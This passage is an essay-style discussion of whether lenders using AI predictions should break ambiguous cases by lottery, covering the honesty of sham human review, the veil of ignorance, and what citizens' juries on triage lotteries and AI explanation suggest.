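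The choice between the random and ignore rules looks like such a case. In the lender's example, both rules make the same number of mistakes of each kind, so a utilitarian has little reason to prefer either, while a strict egalitarian would choose the random rule. If the public still prefers the ignore rule after researchers have tried several descriptions of both, that seems a good enough reason for a lender to use it. But public dislike should count for much less if the random rule prevents a serious harm, such as every lender refusing the same people.

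### Is it honest to hide chance behind a review?

A lender could avoid the public's dislike of lotteries by sending ambiguous applications to a human reviewer. It could then truthfully tell rejected applicants that a specialist had considered their applications. If the reviewer had no new information and couldn't judge the cases any better than the models, they would spend 40 hours on the 120 cases and get about 60 right, the same as flipping a coin.

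The applicant would probably conclude that the specialist had found something wrong with the application. If the lender knows that its reviewers do no better than chance, it is encouraging a false belief. The belief can harm the applicant, who may not try another lender or may try to fix a problem that doesn't exist. It also protects the lender, because people are less likely to ask for evidence that a decision was random or unbiased if they think an expert made it on the merits.

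The Humboldt Foundation's unpublicised draw among research applications raises a similar problem, even if it was as fair as peer review. Losing applicants who didn't know about the draw could easily have assumed that reviewers had judged their proposals weaker than the winning ones.

The best defence of such a review is that deliberation has value even when it doesn't improve the decision. Reading someone's file shows that their case matters. The reviewer can listen to them, answer questions and correct a wrong date or add a missing payslip. A rejected applicant may find the result easier to accept if somebody has considered their case carefully.

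These are good reasons for real deliberation, but most of them don't apply when a reviewer only appears to deliberate. A reviewer who skims a file and guesses hasn't shown the applicant much respect. Reading the file carefully does show respect, but if the reviewer finds no basis for a decision, the final choice is still arbitrary. The lender could keep the benefits of review without deceiving anyone by having the reviewer check for errors and hear from the applicant, then openly draw lots if nothing settles the matter.

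A useful test is whether people would still support a procedure once they all understood it. Football's penalty shoot-out would probably pass, because fans already know that luck plays a large part and enjoy it anyway. Rock-paper-scissors might pass too, since participants in experiments by Bouacida and Foucart preferred it to a lottery even when the losers got the money. We don't know whether people would accept such an open ritual for a loan or a cancer test. Human review would fail if people supported it only because they thought the reviewer had information the models lack.

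### Whose judgement should count?

People can give different answers as citizens and as customers. According to Savulescu and colleagues, an earlier study by the Moral Machine group found that 76% of participants wanted self-driving cars to save the most lives. But when participants rated how willing they were to buy a car on a 100-point scale, they gave 50 to one that would protect them and their families and 19 to one that would sacrifice them.

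The lender's 120 ambiguous applicants have a similar conflict of interest with the people who pay for bad loans. If a loan would benefit them, all 120 should vote for default-good, which approves everyone, but the bank's owners should vote for default-bad if a bad loan costs five times what a good one earns. Applicants can judge well whether a procedure treats them with respect, but this doesn't entitle them to decide how much money other people should lose.

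One way to correct for self-interest is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know which position they would occupy, which the philosopher John Rawls called choosing behind a *veil of ignorance*. Someone who might be either an applicant or an owner would have to consider both kinds of loss. That favours the rule that does the least total harm, which may be a default or review by a good reviewer.

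The veil doesn't help to choose between the random and ignore rules if there is only one lender. Each rule approves 60 of the 120 applicants, so someone who doesn't know which applicant they will be has a 50% chance either way. But with five lenders, separate draws cut the chance of five refusals from 50% to about 3% for an applicant whom half of the good models would approve. The average number of approvals stays the same. Anyone who cares more about getting one loan than about having five offers should therefore choose separate draws.

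Participants in the survey by Meyer and colleagues were already partly behind such a veil, because they didn't know whether the two AIs would disagree about them. They still preferred the ignore rule. But they read about only one organisation and didn't consider what would happen if every organisation used the same model.

An average can also hide disagreement between groups. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 people about hiring and bail algorithms, including some that gave priority to historically marginalised groups. For hiring, liberals rated the algorithms that gave this priority as highly as those that treated everyone alike, while conservatives rated them as poorly as those that favoured privileged groups. For bail, opinions differed by race. A survey's average would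 therefore depend on who took part. Telling participants about past injustice didn't change their views of these algorithms, so more information may not produce agreement about lotteries either.

### What would informed deliberation add?

In a *citizens' jury*, a small group hears from experts, questions them and discusses an issue before reaching a view. No jury seems to have considered a random rule for ambiguous predictions, but similar groups have discussed medical lotteries.

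For *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* (2021), Kuylen, Kim and colleagues held four two-hour workshops with 22 people from London. At first, participants thought equal treatment was the fairest principle, but they rejected a lottery as inappropriate when lives were at stake and preferred "first come, first served". They then realised that people with better access to a hospital would tend to arrive first, but they still didn't favour a lottery. In the end, they wanted teams of doctors to use guidelines with some discretion. Kuylen and colleagues argue that policymakers should take seriously the intuitions that people still hold after this much reflection, instead of assuming that the public needs more education.

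A Canadian group was more open to random selection. Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and colleagues (2024), in *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens on the tiebreaker*, gave 47 people a day of training and, a week later, had them discuss for four hours how to choose between patients with a similar chance of survival. Some accepted a random draw, but only as a last resort. Most preferred to prioritize younger patients, who had lived through fewer stages of life.

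The London group had firmly rejected that argument for favouring the young. Two informed groups can therefore reach opposite conclusions, so an intuition that survives deliberation isn't necessarily correct. The groups disagreed less about lotteries than it seems, because the Canadians discussed only near-ties, whereas the Londoners considered a lottery as a general principle. A review of public consultations, *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols*, also found weak support for random selection, mostly as a last resort. In one consultation, participants suggested a coin flip for the last place in intensive care.

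HERC describes two other juries, of 18 people each, in Manchester and Coventry, that considered whether it matters more for an AI system to be accurate or to explain its decisions. They discussed stroke diagnosis, kidney matching, job applications and a rehabilitation programme for offenders. According to *AI in Business and Society*, the official report found clear preferences for accuracy over explanation in some settings. This suggests that informed people will sometimes give up an explanation for a better decision. That doesn't help the random rule much, because a coin toss offers neither an explanation nor a better decision. A Brussels jury, described in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, discussed an AI system for distributing electricity during shortages, where the good really is scarce.

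Unlike people answering a short survey, members of a citizens' jury on ambiguous predictions could see how often human reviewers are wrong, question people whom a model had refused, and compare an openly explained lottery with a fixed model and a reviewer who has no new information. They could also suggest combinations, such as a review followed by a lottery. But jurors aren't a statistical sample of the public, as the RSA's *What is a citizens' jury?* makes clear, and the experts who brief them may influence their conclusions. Researchers would still need a larger survey to find out how many people agreed with the jury.
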